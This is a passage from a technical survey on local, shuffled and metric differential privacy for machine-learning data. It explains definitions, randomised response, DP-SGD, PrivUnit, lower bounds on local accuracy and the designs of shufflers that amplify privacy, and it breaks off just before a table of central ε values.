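# Local, shuffled and metric differential privacy for machine-learning data

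## The three variants: who adds the noise and who must be trusted

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much the output of a computation can reveal about any one person in the data. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced it in 2006 for statistical databases, whose keepers want to publish totals without exposing information about individuals (Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal, 2025, *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning*). Training a machine-learning model on personal data raises much the same problem, because an attacker with access to the model can sometimes work out whether a given person's record was in the training set. The remedy in both cases is random noise, which someone must add before the result is published.

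In the central model, a trusted collector holds everyone's raw data and adds noise once, to the result. Under local privacy, each person's device adds the noise instead. Shuffled privacy also adds noise on the device, but less of it, and relies on an intermediary that mixes everyone's reports so that the collector cannot tell whose is whose. Metric privacy makes nearby values harder to tell apart than distant ones, and does not specify who adds the noise.

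### The guarantee

A randomised algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's data, and for every set T of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ T] + δ.

Researchers call two such datasets neighbouring. The bound holds in both directions, since D and D′ can swap places. The privacy parameter ε (epsilon) limits how much the two probabilities can differ. At ε = 0.1, one person's data can make any output at most about 11% more likely. At ε = 1 the limit is a factor of 2.72, and at ε = 10 it is a factor of about 22,000, which rules out very little. Smaller ε means stronger privacy and more noise. The parameter δ (delta) allows for rare outputs that exceed the e^ε bound. It must be much smaller than 1/n, where n is the number of people, because an algorithm that publishes one random person's full record would satisfy the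 formula with δ = 1/n.

ε limits how well an attacker can guess from the output whether Alice's data was included. Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal give inequalities relating the attacker's rates of false alarms and missed detections. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, these imply that an attacker who accepts a 5% false-alarm rate will detect Alice's data at most 14% of the time when it is included.

This guarantee covers only Alice's participation, so people can still learn things about her in other ways. In a well-known example, an attacker already knows that the radio host Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. Publishing the average height of Lithuanian women then reveals Gross's height, whether or not she is in the database.

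The choice of neighbours matters as much as ε because it determines what the guarantee protects. Some authors compare datasets in which one person's data changes, while others compare datasets with and without one person. Chatzikokolakis, Andrés and colleagues show in *Broadening the scope of Differential Privacy using metrics* that switching between these conventions at most doubles ε. The difference between protecting a record and protecting a person is larger. OpenDP, an open-source privacy project, illustrates it with taxi trips. A guarantee per trip hides whether any single trip took place, but may reveal roughly how many trips someone took. If one person can take up to ten trips, protecting trips instead of people cuts the noise to a tenth at the same ε. But the factors for the ten trips multiply, so ε = 1 per trip allows a factor of e^10 for a passenger with ten trips, the same 22,000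 as above.

Two further properties make the definition usable for training. Composition is the rule that privacy losses add up when the same person's data is used repeatedly, so two computations at ε = 0.5 together satisfy ε = 1. Training goes back to the same records thousands of times, and there plain addition is too pessimistic. Cheu, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *Distributed Differential Privacy via Shuffling*, state a sharper rule, by which T computations at ε each jointly satisfy

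ε′ = ε(e^ε − 1)T + ε√(2T · ln(1/δ′)),

at the price of an extra slack δ′. For 10,000 steps at ε = 0.01, addition gives 100. The sharper rule gives about 6.3 with δ′ set to one in a million.

The other property is that later processing cannot weaken the guarantee. If a later step sees only the output of M, every result it can produce corresponds to some set of outputs of M, and the formula already bounds the probability of every such set. This covers rounding, further analysis and any inference an attacker makes from the output. If a later step uses the raw data again, this property no longer applies, and the composition rule applies instead.

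Suppose a trusted collector holds yes/no answers from one million people and wants to publish the number of yeses with ε = 1. One person can change that count by at most 1, so the count's sensitivity is 1. The usual method, the Laplace mechanism, adds noise from a Laplace distribution (a sharp peak at zero with tails that fall off exponentially on both sides) whose scale is the sensitivity divided by ε. Here the scale is 1 and the standard deviation is √2, or about 1.4. If 300,000 people answered yes, the collector might publish 300,001.2, and the error would exceed 3 about one time in twenty. The noise would be just as small for a billion people. Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal warn that textbook code for this mechanism can fail, because floating-point rounding leaves gaps in the possible outputs that an attacker can exploit with a few queries.

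### From the device to the published model

Staab, Jovanović and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, follow personal data through a machine-learning system. In their example, a hospital collects patients' data and a cloud company uses it to train a model that predicts disease. An attacker can intercept the data at any handover or be one of the parties. Noise added early often protects against attackers further along too, whereas adding noise only during training means trusting everyone who handled the data earlier. The table follows one person's data along this path. It uses "local ε" for the guarantee on a single report seen with its sender's identity, and "central ε" for the guarantee on what the collector sees or publishes after mixing or aggregation.

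| | Central | Local | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who adds the noise | The collector, once, to the result | Each device, to its own data | Each device, lightly |
| What leaves the device | Raw data | A noisy report | A lightly noised report, encrypted |
| What the intermediary sees | No intermediary | No intermediary | Who sent something, but not what |
| What the collector sees | Everyone's raw data | Each noisy report and its sender | All reports in random order, without senders |
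| What the published model is subject to | Central ε | Local ε | Central ε |
| Left if the collector is dishonest or hacked | Nothing | The full local ε | The full central ε, if the shuffler is honest |
| Left if collector and intermediary collude | No intermediary | No intermediary | Only the weak local ε of each report |
| Left if many other participants drop out | Unchanged | Unchanged | Less, since fewer reports hide each person |

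### The central model and DP-SGD

The "nothing" in the central column is the reason to use the other two variants. Cheu (2022), in *Differential Privacy in the Shuffle Model*, calls the collector a single point of failure. Near and Darais (2023), in *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, a draft for the US standards agency NIST, warn that a breach of the raw data completely nullifies the guarantee for that dataset. In the central variant, differential privacy covers only what the collector publishes, so keeping intruders out of the collector's server depends on ordinary security.

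In return the collector gets the best accuracy, so centrally noised training is the baseline for the other variants. The standard method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD. Ordinary training takes a small random batch of records, computes a gradient for each one (the change to the model's parameters that would reduce its error on that record), moves the model by the average, and repeats. A gradient has no natural maximum length, so no fixed amount of noise could reliably hide one. DP-SGD therefore clips each gradient to a cap. With a cap of 1, a gradient of length 7 shrinks to length 1 and a gradient of length 0.4 stays as it is. The program sums the clipped gradients, adds Gaussian (bell-curve) noise in proportion to the cap, and updates the model. Each update is then differentially private. Composition gives the total privacy loss over all updates, and the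 rule on later processing covers the finished model and anything people do with it. The guarantee protects whatever the cap applies to, either a person's whole contribution or a single record.

Programmers also use "shuffling" to mean reordering training batches between passes over the data, but this reordering happens on the collector's own server and doesn't hide anyone's identity from the collector.

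### Local privacy

Canonne (2020), in *Trust Models, and Notions of Privacy*, sorts the models by whom a user trusts with sensitive data. The user trusts only the server in the central model and nobody in the local model.

Formally, each device runs a local randomiser R on its own value. R is (ε, δ)-locally private if, for every two values x and x′ that a person could hold and every set T of possible reports,

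Pr[R(x) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε · Pr[R(x′) ∈ T] + δ.

The formula looks the same as before, but the input is now one person's value instead of a whole dataset. The definition doesn't use neighbouring inputs, because any two values must be hard to tell apart. If one device holds many records, the bound can cover the whole collection. *Metric Differential Privacy at the User-Level Via the Earth Mover's Distance* (2024) defines user-level local privacy this way, for any two collections a user might hold.

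For a yes/no question, the classic local randomiser is randomised response, in which each person answers truthfully with a known probability above one half and falsely otherwise. At ε = 1 the probability of a true answer is e/(1 + e), about 73%, so a "yes" is e (about 2.72) times as likely from someone whose true answer is yes as from someone whose true answer is no. The collector can correct for the known rate of false answers when it estimates the total. A thief who steals the collector's files gets only the noisy answers. The estimate is less accurate than a trusted collector's, because the separate noise from n people adds up to an error of order √n/ε, compared with 1/ε for the trusted collector.

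Local differential privacy still requires some trust, because the guarantee depends on the software that draws the random numbers. In *A Graph-Based Framework for Extending Metric Differential Privacy Mechanisms*, Liu and Qiu (2026) explicitly assume that in a local deployment the server may do anything with the reports but does not control the randomiser, which each user applies faithfully. If the collector also writes the app, users must trust the collector to have written it honestly. They can at least, in principle, inspect what leaves their own phone, but they cannot inspect what happens on a server.

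### Shuffled privacy

A shuffled protocol has three parts. Each device applies a randomiser R and sends one or more messages, a shuffler S puts all the messages into a uniformly random order, and the collector runs an analysis A on the result. Cheu and colleagues call the protocol (ε, δ)-differentially private if the shuffler's output,

S(R(x₁), …, R(xₙ)),

satisfies the central definition for any two datasets that differ in one person's value. The analysis A does not appear in the condition. Later processing cannot hurt, so the collector can be as hostile as it likes. Without the random reordering the same protocol would be an ordinary local one. With it, each person's report hides among everyone else's, and a weak local ε can become a much smaller central ε, an effect known as amplification by shuffling.

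Sources differ slightly on what the shuffler does. In NIST's *Threat Models for Differential Privacy*, a blog post from around 2020, shufflers add some noise before they forward a batch. In the formal model of Cheu and colleagues, shufflers only permute the batch, and all the noise comes from the devices. Shuffling proofs based on this definition need only the permutation.

*The Privacy Blanket of the Shuffle Model* (2019) treats the shuffler as perfectly secure. One way to approximate this is a mixnet, a chain of servers that handles messages encrypted in several layers. Each server strips one layer, reorders the batch and passes it on. Cheu and colleagues point out that one honest server is enough, since a single secret random reordering makes the final order random. Relying on one honest server is a much weaker assumption than trusting a collector with raw data, but the protection still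 fails if all the operators collude.

If they all do cooperate with the collector, only the noise from their own device protects each person. Cheu and colleagues prove that when each person sends one message, a protocol with central guarantee ε always has a local guarantee at least as strong as ε + ln n. For the million people with ε = 1, that bound is 14.8, which is hardly any protection because it allows a report to be about 2.7 million times likelier under one answer than the other. A designer can strengthen the local guarantee by adding more noise on each device, but this makes the results somewhat less accurate. The theorem gives no such bound for protocols in which people send several messages.

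In the shuffled model, people's privacy also depends on other participants, because the central ε is a property of the whole batch. Fake messages do not weaken privacy as long as they are independent of honest people's data, so n in the theorems can stand for a lower bound on the number of honest participants. But if a system is designed for a million reports and receives only ten thousand, its guarantee is weaker than planned unless its designers allowed for missing reports. *The Limits of Pan Privacy and Shuffle Privacy for Learning and Estimation* (2020) addresses this with a "robust" version of the definition, which requires the reports from some fraction of the users to be differentially private even without the rest.

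Secure aggregation also removes the need for a trusted collector. It uses cryptography to let the collector learn only the sum of the reports, so each device can add only part of the noise that the total needs. General-purpose secure computation could in principle reproduce the central model exactly, but according to NIST's post, it is several orders of magnitude slower than ordinary computation in most cases.

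### Metric privacy

Local and shuffled privacy change who must be trusted. Metric privacy changes which inputs must look alike, and how closely. Chatzikokolakis and colleagues published the general definition in 2013. Take any set of secrets with a distance d between them, where d is symmetric, is zero from a secret to itself, and obeys the triangle inequality. In the form now common, a mechanism M is metrically private if, for every two secrets x and x′ and every set T of outputs,

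Pr[M(x) ∈ T] ≤ e^(ε·d(x, x′)) · Pr[M(x′) ∈ T].

Metric differential privacy requires close secrets to produce nearly the same output distribution, but lets the distributions differ more as the secrets get farther apart. In the original example, the secret is a location. Someone may not mind revealing that they are in Paris rather than New York, but still want to hide whether they are at the Moulin Rouge or at the office in Place d'Italie. If distance is measured in kilometres, ε is measured per kilometre. At ε = 0.5 per kilometre, the probability of any output differs by a factor of at most about 1.1 between two cafés 200 metres apart. The Moulin Rouge and Place d'Italie are about 6 kilometres apart, which allows a factor of about 20, so anyone who wants to hide that difference needs a smaller ε. Between Paris and New York, the bound is too large to give any meaningful protection.

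The formula does not specify who runs M, and it includes the older definitions as special cases. As *Universal Exact Compression of Differentially Private Mechanisms* (2024) explains, the formula gives ordinary central privacy when the secrets are whole databases and d counts the people whose data differ between them. It gives local privacy when the secret is one person's value and d is 1 between any two different values. A designer can choose a finer distance in either setting.

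Most applications of metric differential privacy add the noise on the user's device. In Liu and Qiu's set-up, the collector is untrusted, as in local privacy. The survey *A Decade of Metric Differential Privacy* (2025) finds that the metric definition differs from the local one in its distance term. Typical distances are geographic distance for places and, for texts, the smallest total change needed to turn one document's words into another's. For both kinds of data, the noise spreads outputs around the true point.

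Chatzikokolakis and colleagues also apply the metric variant in the central setting, where a trusted collector adds the noise. In one example, the collector wants to publish the earliest date on which anyone in a group joined a social network, and the possible dates span about 5,000 days. Ordinary differential privacy must hide a change from any date to any other, so at ε = 0.1 the noise has a scale of 50,000 days and the answer is useless. A metric guarantee that gives this protection only between dates up to five days apart needs a scale of 50 days. This privacy is weaker, and it is reasonable only if revealing the rough date is harmless.

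In the other example, which concerns salaries, the metric guarantee is stronger than the ordinary one. The distance between two salaries is their difference divided by the largest possible difference, so it is never more than 1. Everyone then keeps at least the protection of ordinary ε-differential privacy, and a salary of 20,000 becomes almost impossible to distinguish from one of 20,001. For sums, averages and percentiles, this extra protection requires no more noise than ordinary differential privacy.

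Whether metric privacy is stronger or weaker than the alternatives thus depends on how its designer scales the distance. This matters for places and texts, but not for the million yes/no answers, because there is only one distance between yes and no. An ε per kilometre is not comparable with an ε per person. Liu and Qiu add that the benefits of metric privacy are less evident where data has no meaningful distance, and they list a poorly chosen distance among the ways a deployment can expose people to profiling or tracking.

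## What the proofs say about noise added at the source

Local privacy reduces accuracy. The reduction is moderate and easy to calculate exactly for a yes/no question, but for the gradients used to train a model it grows with the number of parameters.

### Counting with randomised response

Stanley Warner proposed randomised response in 1965 to reduce evasive answers to embarrassing survey questions. To meet a chosen ε, each person answers truthfully with probability p = e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and falsely with probability 1 − p = 1/(1 + e^ε). No higher p would satisfy local privacy at that ε. *Minimax Optimal Procedures for Locally Private Estimation* (Duchi, Jordan and Wainwright, 2016) explains that, under any method that satisfies local privacy at ε, an attacker who sees one report and must choose between two equally likely true values will be wrong with probability at least 1/(1 + e^ε), or 27%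 at ε = 1. Under randomised response, the best possible attacker is wrong exactly that often.

The collector knows p, so it can correct for the false answers. If Y of the n people have yes as their true answer, the expected number C of reported yeses is

E[C] = pY + (1 − p)(n − Y),

and solving for Y gives the estimate

Ŷ = (C − (1 − p)n) / (2p − 1).

In the running example, 300,000 of the million people would truthfully say yes. With ε = 1, about 219,300 of those 300,000 report yes, and about 188,300 of the other 700,000 falsely report yes, so the collector sees roughly 407,600 yeses. The formula's estimate is 300,000 on average.

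Each report has variance p(1 − p), whatever the person's true answer. The reports are independent, so their variances add up to np(1 − p), and the standard deviation of C is the square root of that, about 443. Dividing by 2p − 1, which is 0.462 here, corrects the bias but also stretches the error. The standard deviation of the estimate is

√n · e^(ε/2) / (e^ε − 1),

or about 960, compared with 1.4 for a trusted collector.

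The error grows as √n because the false answers partly cancel. Some raise the count and others lower it, so a hundred times as many people produce only ten times the error.

A standard deviation of 960 in a count over a million people is about 0.1 percentage points, which is fine for a survey. If the million are a random sample from a larger population, sampling alone causes a standard deviation of about 460. Adding the two variances shows that a survey with randomised response at ε = 1 needs about 5.4 times as many people as one with raw answers to be equally accurate. But if only 500 people in the million have a rare disease, the standard deviation from randomised response is about twice the number the collector is trying to find. Raising ε to 5 reduces that standard deviation to about 83.

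*Local Privacy and Minimax Bounds* (Duchi, Jordan and Wainwright, 2013) extends the method to questions with d possible answers. Each person writes the answer as a list of d bits with a single 1, then randomises every bit separately, using ε/2 because changing the answer changes two bits. The squared error, summed over the d estimated shares, is about d/(nε²), whereas raw answers would give less than 1/n. The paper also proves that for ε up to 1/4 and large n, no local method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor, so Warner's survey trick is close to the best possible.

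### Averaging gradients

To train a model, the collector needs an average of vectors instead of a count. Suppose each of n devices computes a gradient with d coordinates, one per model parameter, and clips it to length at most 1. Up to constant factors, the best achievable squared error of the average is

- d·ln(1/δ) / (n²ε²) with a trusted collector,
- d / (n·min(ε, ε²)) under local privacy.

The central formula follows from clipping, which limits how far one person can move the average to 2/n. Gaussian noise of about √ln(1/δ)/(nε) on each coordinate is therefore enough, and the squared errors of the d coordinates add up. The local formula has n where the central one has n² because, as in the count, there are n separate noises instead of one. Because of the minimum in the local formula, the error falls as 1/ε² while ε is below 1, but only as 1/ε above that. Feldman and Talwar (2021) note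 in *Lossless Compression of Efficient Private Local Randomizers* that in some other problems the error falls much faster at large ε, as e^(−ε/2). The count above is an example.

For a model with a million parameters, a million people and ε = 1, the local formula gives a squared error of 1. An average of vectors no longer than 1 is also no longer than 1, so the noise is as large as the largest possible signal. The real signal is usually smaller, because different people's gradients partly cancel. With a trusted collector and δ = 10⁻⁸, the squared error is about 0.00002, which means a noise vector of length 0.004. Even for a single training step, shrinking the local noise to a tenth of its length would take a hundred million people or ε = 100.

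*Lower Bounds for Locally Private Estimation via Communication Complexity* (Duchi and Rogers, 2019) explains the factor d in terms of information. A locally private report conveys roughly min(ε, ε²) bits, while describing d unrelated coordinates takes about d bits. So n noisy reports are about as informative as n·min(ε, ε²)/d raw ones. In the example, a million people's noisy gradients are about as informative as one person's raw gradient.

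### A near-optimal randomiser for vectors

Constant factors also matter at this scale. Duchi, Jordan and Wainwright (2016) compared Laplace noise with a randomiser designed to match their lower bound, using survey data about drug use. At the same ε, their randomiser had about a fifth of the mean squared error of Laplace noise.

For gradients the best-studied randomiser is PrivUnit, from Bhowmick, Duchi and colleagues (2018), in *Protection Against Reconstruction and Its Applications in Private Federated Learning*. It takes a vector v of length exactly 1, which is a point on a sphere in d dimensions. (A gradient's length, if it varies, needs a separate randomiser.)

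1. Mark out a cap around v, made up of all the directions whose inner product with v is at least some threshold γ.
2. With probability p, pick a direction uniformly at random from the cap. Otherwise pick one uniformly from the rest of the sphere.
3. Multiply the chosen direction by a fixed factor, which makes the average report equal to v, and send the result.

The privacy proof is short. Let q be the fraction of the sphere outside the cap. Compared with a uniform choice, a direction inside the cap is p/(1 − q) times as likely and a direction outside it is (1 − p)/q times as likely. Another person's gradient has a cap of the same size in a different place, so the probability of any report can differ between the two people by at most the ratio of those numbers,

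p/(1 − p) · q/(1 − q),

and PrivUnit is ε-private as long as this is at most e^ε. If γ = 0, the cap is half the sphere, and the method becomes randomised response to the question of which half v points into. A smaller cap gives directions closer to v but, at the same ε, forces the device to choose from it less often.

For a million parameters and ε = 1, the best setting is a cap covering about a third of the sphere, chosen with probability about 59%. In so many dimensions, nearly every direction in the cap is almost perpendicular to v, so each device has to scale its vector up to about 2,500 times the length of the one it is reporting. Averaging a million of these vectors reduces the length of the error a thousandfold, to about 2.5 times that of the longest possible average. With the true constant, the error is larger than the formula suggested.

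Asi, Feldman and Talwar (2022), in *Optimal Algorithms for Mean Estimation under Local Differential Privacy*, prove that PrivUnit with the best p and γ has the smallest worst-case error of any one-round local protocol whose estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average. They first show that, for any such protocol, plain averaging of suitable reports does at least as well. They then rotate the vectors at random, which makes the error the same in every direction. Finding the best randomiser is then a linear program, and one of its solutions is a PrivUnit setting. The theorem does not cover biased estimates, which can have a smaller error here. A collector that ignored all the reports and always answered zero would have a squared error of at most 1, against about 6.3 for PrivUnit.

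A PrivUnit report is also as long as the model, which is a lot of data to send from a phone. Feldman and Talwar shorten it with a pseudo-random generator, a program that expands a short random seed into a long random-looking string. The device tries seeds until it finds one whose expansion is an acceptable report, then sends only the seed, typically under 1,024 bits. The loss of accuracy and privacy is negligible under standard cryptographic assumptions. If the generator were flawed, ε would at most double.

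### Why no local method can do much better

These limits come from minimax analysis, which finds the smallest worst-case error that any method can achieve. *Local Privacy, Data Processing Inequalities, and Minimax Rates* (Duchi, Jordan and Wainwright, 2013) starts from the problem of telling two populations apart. Suppose that 50% would say yes in one and 51% in the other. After randomised response at ε = 0.1, the shares of reported yeses are 50% and 50.05%, so telling the populations apart takes about 400 times as many people. The paper proves that every local randomiser shrinks the difference between populations in this way. When ε is small, n randomised reports are therefore no more informative than about nε² unrandomised ones. In many problems with d coordinates, they are about as informative as nε²/d unrandomised ones.

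The penalty is harsher when the data has no fixed range. If the collector knows only that a quantity has variance at most 1, the squared error of its estimated mean falls as 1/√(nε²) instead of 1/n. At ε = 1, noisy reports from a million people give about the same accuracy as raw data from a thousand. This is one reason gradient clipping matters so much in local training.

Most of the early bounds covered only small ε, or protocols in which each person reports once. Duchi and Rogers remove both restrictions, and their bounds also hold for several weaker forms of differential privacy. They apply the result to logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes/no label from a list of features. With d features and a large number n of people, the fitted model's prediction loss exceeds the best model's by at least a constant times (d/n)·(d/min(ε, ε²)). The usual rate without privacy is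 d/n. With 100 features and ε = 1, matching the accuracy of raw data takes roughly 100 times as many people.

For some learning problems, collecting data from more people is not a practical way to make up for noise added at the source. Kasiviswanathan, Lee and colleagues (2008) studied one such problem, parity functions, in *What Can We Learn Privately?* Each example is a string of d bits, and its label depends on whether the number of ones in a secret set of positions is odd or even. Finding the set from raw data is easy, because each example is a linear equation and slightly more than d of them usually identify it. A trusted collector can also find it privately, with roughly 1/ε times as many examples.

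Kasiviswanathan and colleagues prove that a problem can be learned under local differential privacy exactly when it can be learned from statistical queries, which return the approximate average of a function over the population. To answer such a query locally, each person computes the function on their own data and adds noise, and the collector averages the results, using a new group of people for each query. Conversely, the probability of receiving a given report is itself an average over the population, so a learner with access to averages can simulate the reports.

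Averages reveal almost nothing about parity. On random examples, a guess matches the labels exactly half the time whether it is wrong about one position or all of them. No learner can learn parity over d bits with 2^(d/3) queries answered to within 2^(−d/3). For 120 bits, that is about a trillion queries.

The parity result does not rule out gradient training, since each step needs only an average gradient. The main obstacle is the factor d.

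### What further rounds can recover

In a one-round protocol, every device sends its report without seeing anyone else's. Training doesn't work like this, because each gradient depends on the current model, which depends on earlier reports. Collectors can instead question people in sequence, once each, or return to the same people several times under one total ε.

Kasiviswanathan and colleagues constructed a problem, masked parity, in which a second round of questions exponentially reduces the number of people needed. Each example includes a switch. When the switch is on, the label reveals one bit of the secret set. When it is off, the label is the parity over that set, and one more secret bit determines whether all of these labels are flipped. In the first round the collector learns the set from the switched-on examples, and in the second it asks a single question to find the extra bit.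 A one-round collector must choose all its questions before it knows the set, so it faces the original parity problem and would need exponentially many people to get much more than three quarters of the labels right. They note that interaction is difficult in practice and sometimes impossible, for instance when an interviewer collects answers at a polling station.

Masked parity is an artificial problem, but *Locally Private Learning without Interaction Requires Separation* (2018) connects one-round learning in general to margin complexity. Margin complexity measures how wide a gap a linear rule can leave between the two labels.

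*Exponential Separations in Local Differential Privacy* (2019) presents a problem for which protocols that question each person once need exponentially more people than protocols that can question the same people again. This weakens the parity result a little, because its exponential bound on the number of people covers only protocols that question each person once. Whether questioning people repeatedly would get around that bound was still open in 2019, though the paper conjectures that it would not.

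Extra rounds barely improve the accuracy of an average, because the bound by Duchi and Rogers holds for any number of rounds and PrivUnit reaches it in one, up to a constant. *Sharp Critical Rates for Locally Private Distribution Estimation* (2026) proves similarly that extra rounds under a fixed total ε do not improve the rate for estimating the shape of a smooth distribution. A collector training a model may need several rounds to compute the right gradients, but those rounds will reduce the noise in each average by at most a constant factor.

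### When people trust some others

All these bounds assume that people trust nobody. *Differential Privacy on Trust Graphs* (Ghazi, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) studies the cases between trusting nobody and trusting one central party. It uses a graph in which each person is a point and a line joins two people who trust each other with their data. Trust-graph privacy requires everything Alice and her trusted contacts exchange with the people she doesn't trust to be differentially private with respect to her data. This is the central model when everyone trusts one central party and nobody else, and the local model when the graph has no lines.

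The simplest protocol needs a dominating set, a group of people such that everyone is either in the group or trusts someone in it. Each person sends their raw value to a trusted member, and each member publishes a subtotal with Laplace noise. For a yes/no count, the squared error is 2|T|/ε², where |T| is the size of the group. If 100 trusted members covered the million people in the running example, the standard deviation at ε = 1 would be about 14, compared with 1.4 in the central model and 960 in the local model.

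Finding the smallest such group is computationally hard, so the paper also gives a protocol based on linear programming, which a computer can solve quickly. Each person splits their value into random shares that reveal nothing separately and sends one to each trusted contact. Each contact then publishes a noisy sum of the shares they receive, adding only part of the total noise. On some graphs this reduces the squared error by a factor of up to about log n.

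The lower bound depends on the packing number, the size of the largest group in which no two people trust each other or share a trusted contact. The protocol can therefore do no better for this group than a local protocol with that many participants. The upper and lower bounds don't always match. In *Differential privacy on trust graphs*, a blog post on the same work, Manurangsi and Wang (2025) show a graph whose smallest dominating set has four members but whose packing number is 1. Closing the gap is an open problem.

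On nine real networks, including email and social networks, the error was often well below that of local privacy. The same protocols can sum gradients. With 100 trusted members, the noise vector in the average would be about ten times as long as with a single trusted collector, or 0.04 in the million-parameter example. But Alice's privacy now depends on her contacts, and one dishonest contact can be enough to break it. Ghazi and colleagues therefore offer a robust version that tolerates up to a chosen number of compromised contacts but adds more noise.

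### What worst-case bounds leave open

A minimax bound describes the hardest population in a class, and real data may be easier. Duchi and Rogers note that their bounds rely on the coordinates being unrelated, and that faster rates are possible when they are correlated. The coordinates of a neural network's gradient are probably related, but these theorems don't establish how much a local method could gain from that.

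At small ε, the penalty for dimension remains even on easy problems. Bhowmick and colleagues discuss work by Duchi and Feng Ruan, who argue that worst-case analysis is too conservative and derive limits for each particular problem instead. In an easy problem, no single person has much influence on the fitted model, and a trusted collector can sometimes use this to add less noise. A device cannot, because it has to hide the largest influence its owner could have had, even if the actual influence is tiny.

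Bhowmick and colleagues respond by allowing a much larger local ε, in some cases one that grows with d, and adding a layer of central privacy. They argue that an onlooker who knows little about a person, such as a curious employee, is trying to reconstruct something like a photograph from a noisy gradient. If the vector is equally likely to point in any direction, that onlooker's typical error stays about as large as the vector until ε is close to d, which would permit a very large ε for a model with a million parameters. But the argument doesn't cover someone who has already narrowed the possibilities to two photographs. That person faces the guessing problem from the start of this section, and at ε = 100 the guaranteed error rate of 1/(1 + e^100) is practically zero.

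## What the proofs say about shuffling

Shuffling lets each device add much less noise than local privacy requires, because people's reports help hide one another. The reduction grows with the number of participants and depends on how many messages each one sends.

### How to build a shuffler

*PROCHLO* (Bittau, Erlingsson and colleagues, 2017) gave the first full design for shuffling. The team, mostly at Google, had spent three years collecting locally private reports from the Chrome browser, and the noise had often left developers without a useful signal. Even with a billion reports, they could miss something that a million people had in common. Learning which of 1,000 apps used which of 100 system functions would have required reports from about a trillion people.

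The design has three steps, called encode, shuffle and analyse. An encoder on each device trims the data, may add noise or split a record into fragments, and encrypts the result in two layers. The shuffler can open only the outer layer. It deletes network addresses and arrival times, waits for a large batch (a day's reports, for instance), puts the batch in random order, and discards any group of similar reports that is too small to hide its members. The minimum group size is slightly random, so an attacker learns little from seeing that a group survived. The collector then opens the inner layer and computes the statistics.

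The two layers of encryption divide knowledge between the parties as shown in the first section's table, except that PROCHLO's shuffler also learns when each report was sent and which group it belongs to. If a designer leaves out the devices' noise and relies on fragments and group sizes, people may have no protection left when the shuffler and the collector collude. Cheu and colleagues dropped the group-size rule and analyzed how much privacy the devices' noise and the random order provide by themselves, and most later proofs take the same approach.

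One way to run a shuffler that the collector doesn't control is the chain of relay servers, or mixnet, from the first section, which needs only one honest relay. Nobody can match that relay's outgoing messages to its incoming ones by their appearance, because removing a layer of encryption makes each message look different. A dishonest relay might still replace other people's messages with fakes, leaving Alice's as the only real one. To prevent this, relays can supply a cryptographic proof that they passed on exactly the messages they received.

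PROCHLO instead runs its shuffler on trusted hardware, inside an Intel SGX enclave, a protected part of a processor whose memory even the machine's owner cannot read. The chip signs a statement identifying the running program and its encryption key, and each phone checks this statement before sending anything. The collector can then host the shuffler on its own machines. The enclave had only 92 MB of private memory, so most of the batch had to stay encrypted outside it, and the program had to move records in a pattern that revealed nothing about their final order.

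Researchers have since extracted secrets from enclaves by watching which memory addresses a program uses and which branches it takes. *Fully Oblivious Differential Privacy for Frequency Estimation in the Augmented Shuffle Model* (Murakami, Sei and Eriguchi, 2026) presents counting programs that hide both. They take at most 16 hours for 100 million people and 100 million possible answers. The devices add no noise, and the enclave discards some real reports at random and adds fake ones. People therefore have no local guarantee if the hardware fails.

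*Amplification by Shuffling without Shuffling* (Balle, Bell and Gascón, 2023) describes a protocol in which participants' own devices shuffle encrypted messages for an untrusted server. To limit each device's work, the protocol arranges the n messages in a square grid. Different devices shuffle the rows, the server swaps rows and columns, and other devices shuffle the new rows. No device handles much more than √n messages at a time, which is 1,000 for a million people. After two passes the order is only approximately random, which weakens the privacy guarantee.

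### Why a crowd of noisy reports hides one person

*The Privacy Blanket of the Shuffle Model* is based on the fact that, in randomised response with a local ε of ε₀, answering falsely with probability 1/(e^ε₀ + 1) is the same as ignoring the true answer with probability 2/(e^ε₀ + 1) and reporting a fair coin flip instead. At ε₀ = 4, about 3.6% of people, or 36,000 in a million, report coin flips.

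In the worst case, the attacker knows everyone else's true answer and can set aside every report except Alice's and the 36,000 coin flips, but Alice's report is still mixed in with the coin flips. The number of yeses among the coin flips has a standard deviation of about 95, and Alice can change the total by only 1. The coin flips are the "blanket" that covers Alice. Every local randomiser that satisfies pure local privacy (δ = 0) has a blanket, which is the part of its output that doesn't depend on the input.

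In the same picture, there are about 2n/e^ε₀ coin flips when ε₀ is large, and their total varies by an amount proportional to the square root of that number. Alice's influence relative to this variation, and therefore the central ε, is proportional to e^(ε₀/2)/√n.

For general randomisers, an earlier bound by Úlfar Erlingsson and colleagues grew as e^(3ε₀)/√n, and the general blanket bound as e^(ε₀)/√n. *Hiding Among the Clones* (Feldman, McMillan and Talwar, 2020) improved this to e^(ε₀/2)/√n for every local randomiser, which is the best possible scaling. At ε₀ = 4, the factor multiplying 1/√n is about 160,000 in the first bound, 55 in the second and 7 in the third.

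In the proof, Alice's value is either x or x′, and the attacker wants to know which. Local privacy requires that any report be at least e^(−ε₀) times as likely from Bob as from a person who held x, and the same holds for x′. Bob's randomiser can therefore be described as a mixture: with probability e^(−ε₀)/2 it draws a report exactly as if he held x, with the same probability it draws one as if he held x′, and otherwise it does something else. Reports of the first two kinds are clones of Alice's possible reports. The attacker has to detect one extra clone of either kind in a batch where the number of each kind is random. This reduces the problem to the one about coin flips for any local randomiser.

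The proof also covers protocols in which each person's randomiser depends on earlier reports, as happens in training. It covers secure aggregation too, because anyone who has the shuffled reports can add them up, and later processing cannot weaken a privacy guarantee.

### The size of the reduction

Feldman, McMillan and Talwar (2022), in *Stronger Privacy Amplification by Shuffling for Rényi and Approximate Differential Privacy*, refined the argument so that it produces about twice as many clones when ε₀ is above 1. The resulting formula for the central ε is

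ε = ln( 1 + (e^ε₀ − 1) · [ 4√(2 ln(4/δ)) / √((e^ε₀ + 1)n) + 4/n ] ),

provided that

ε₀ ≤ ln( n / (8 ln(2/δ)) − 1 ).

If ε₀ is larger than this, the theorem gives no amplification, so the central ε is ε₀. The table shows the central ε for δ = 10⁻⁶.

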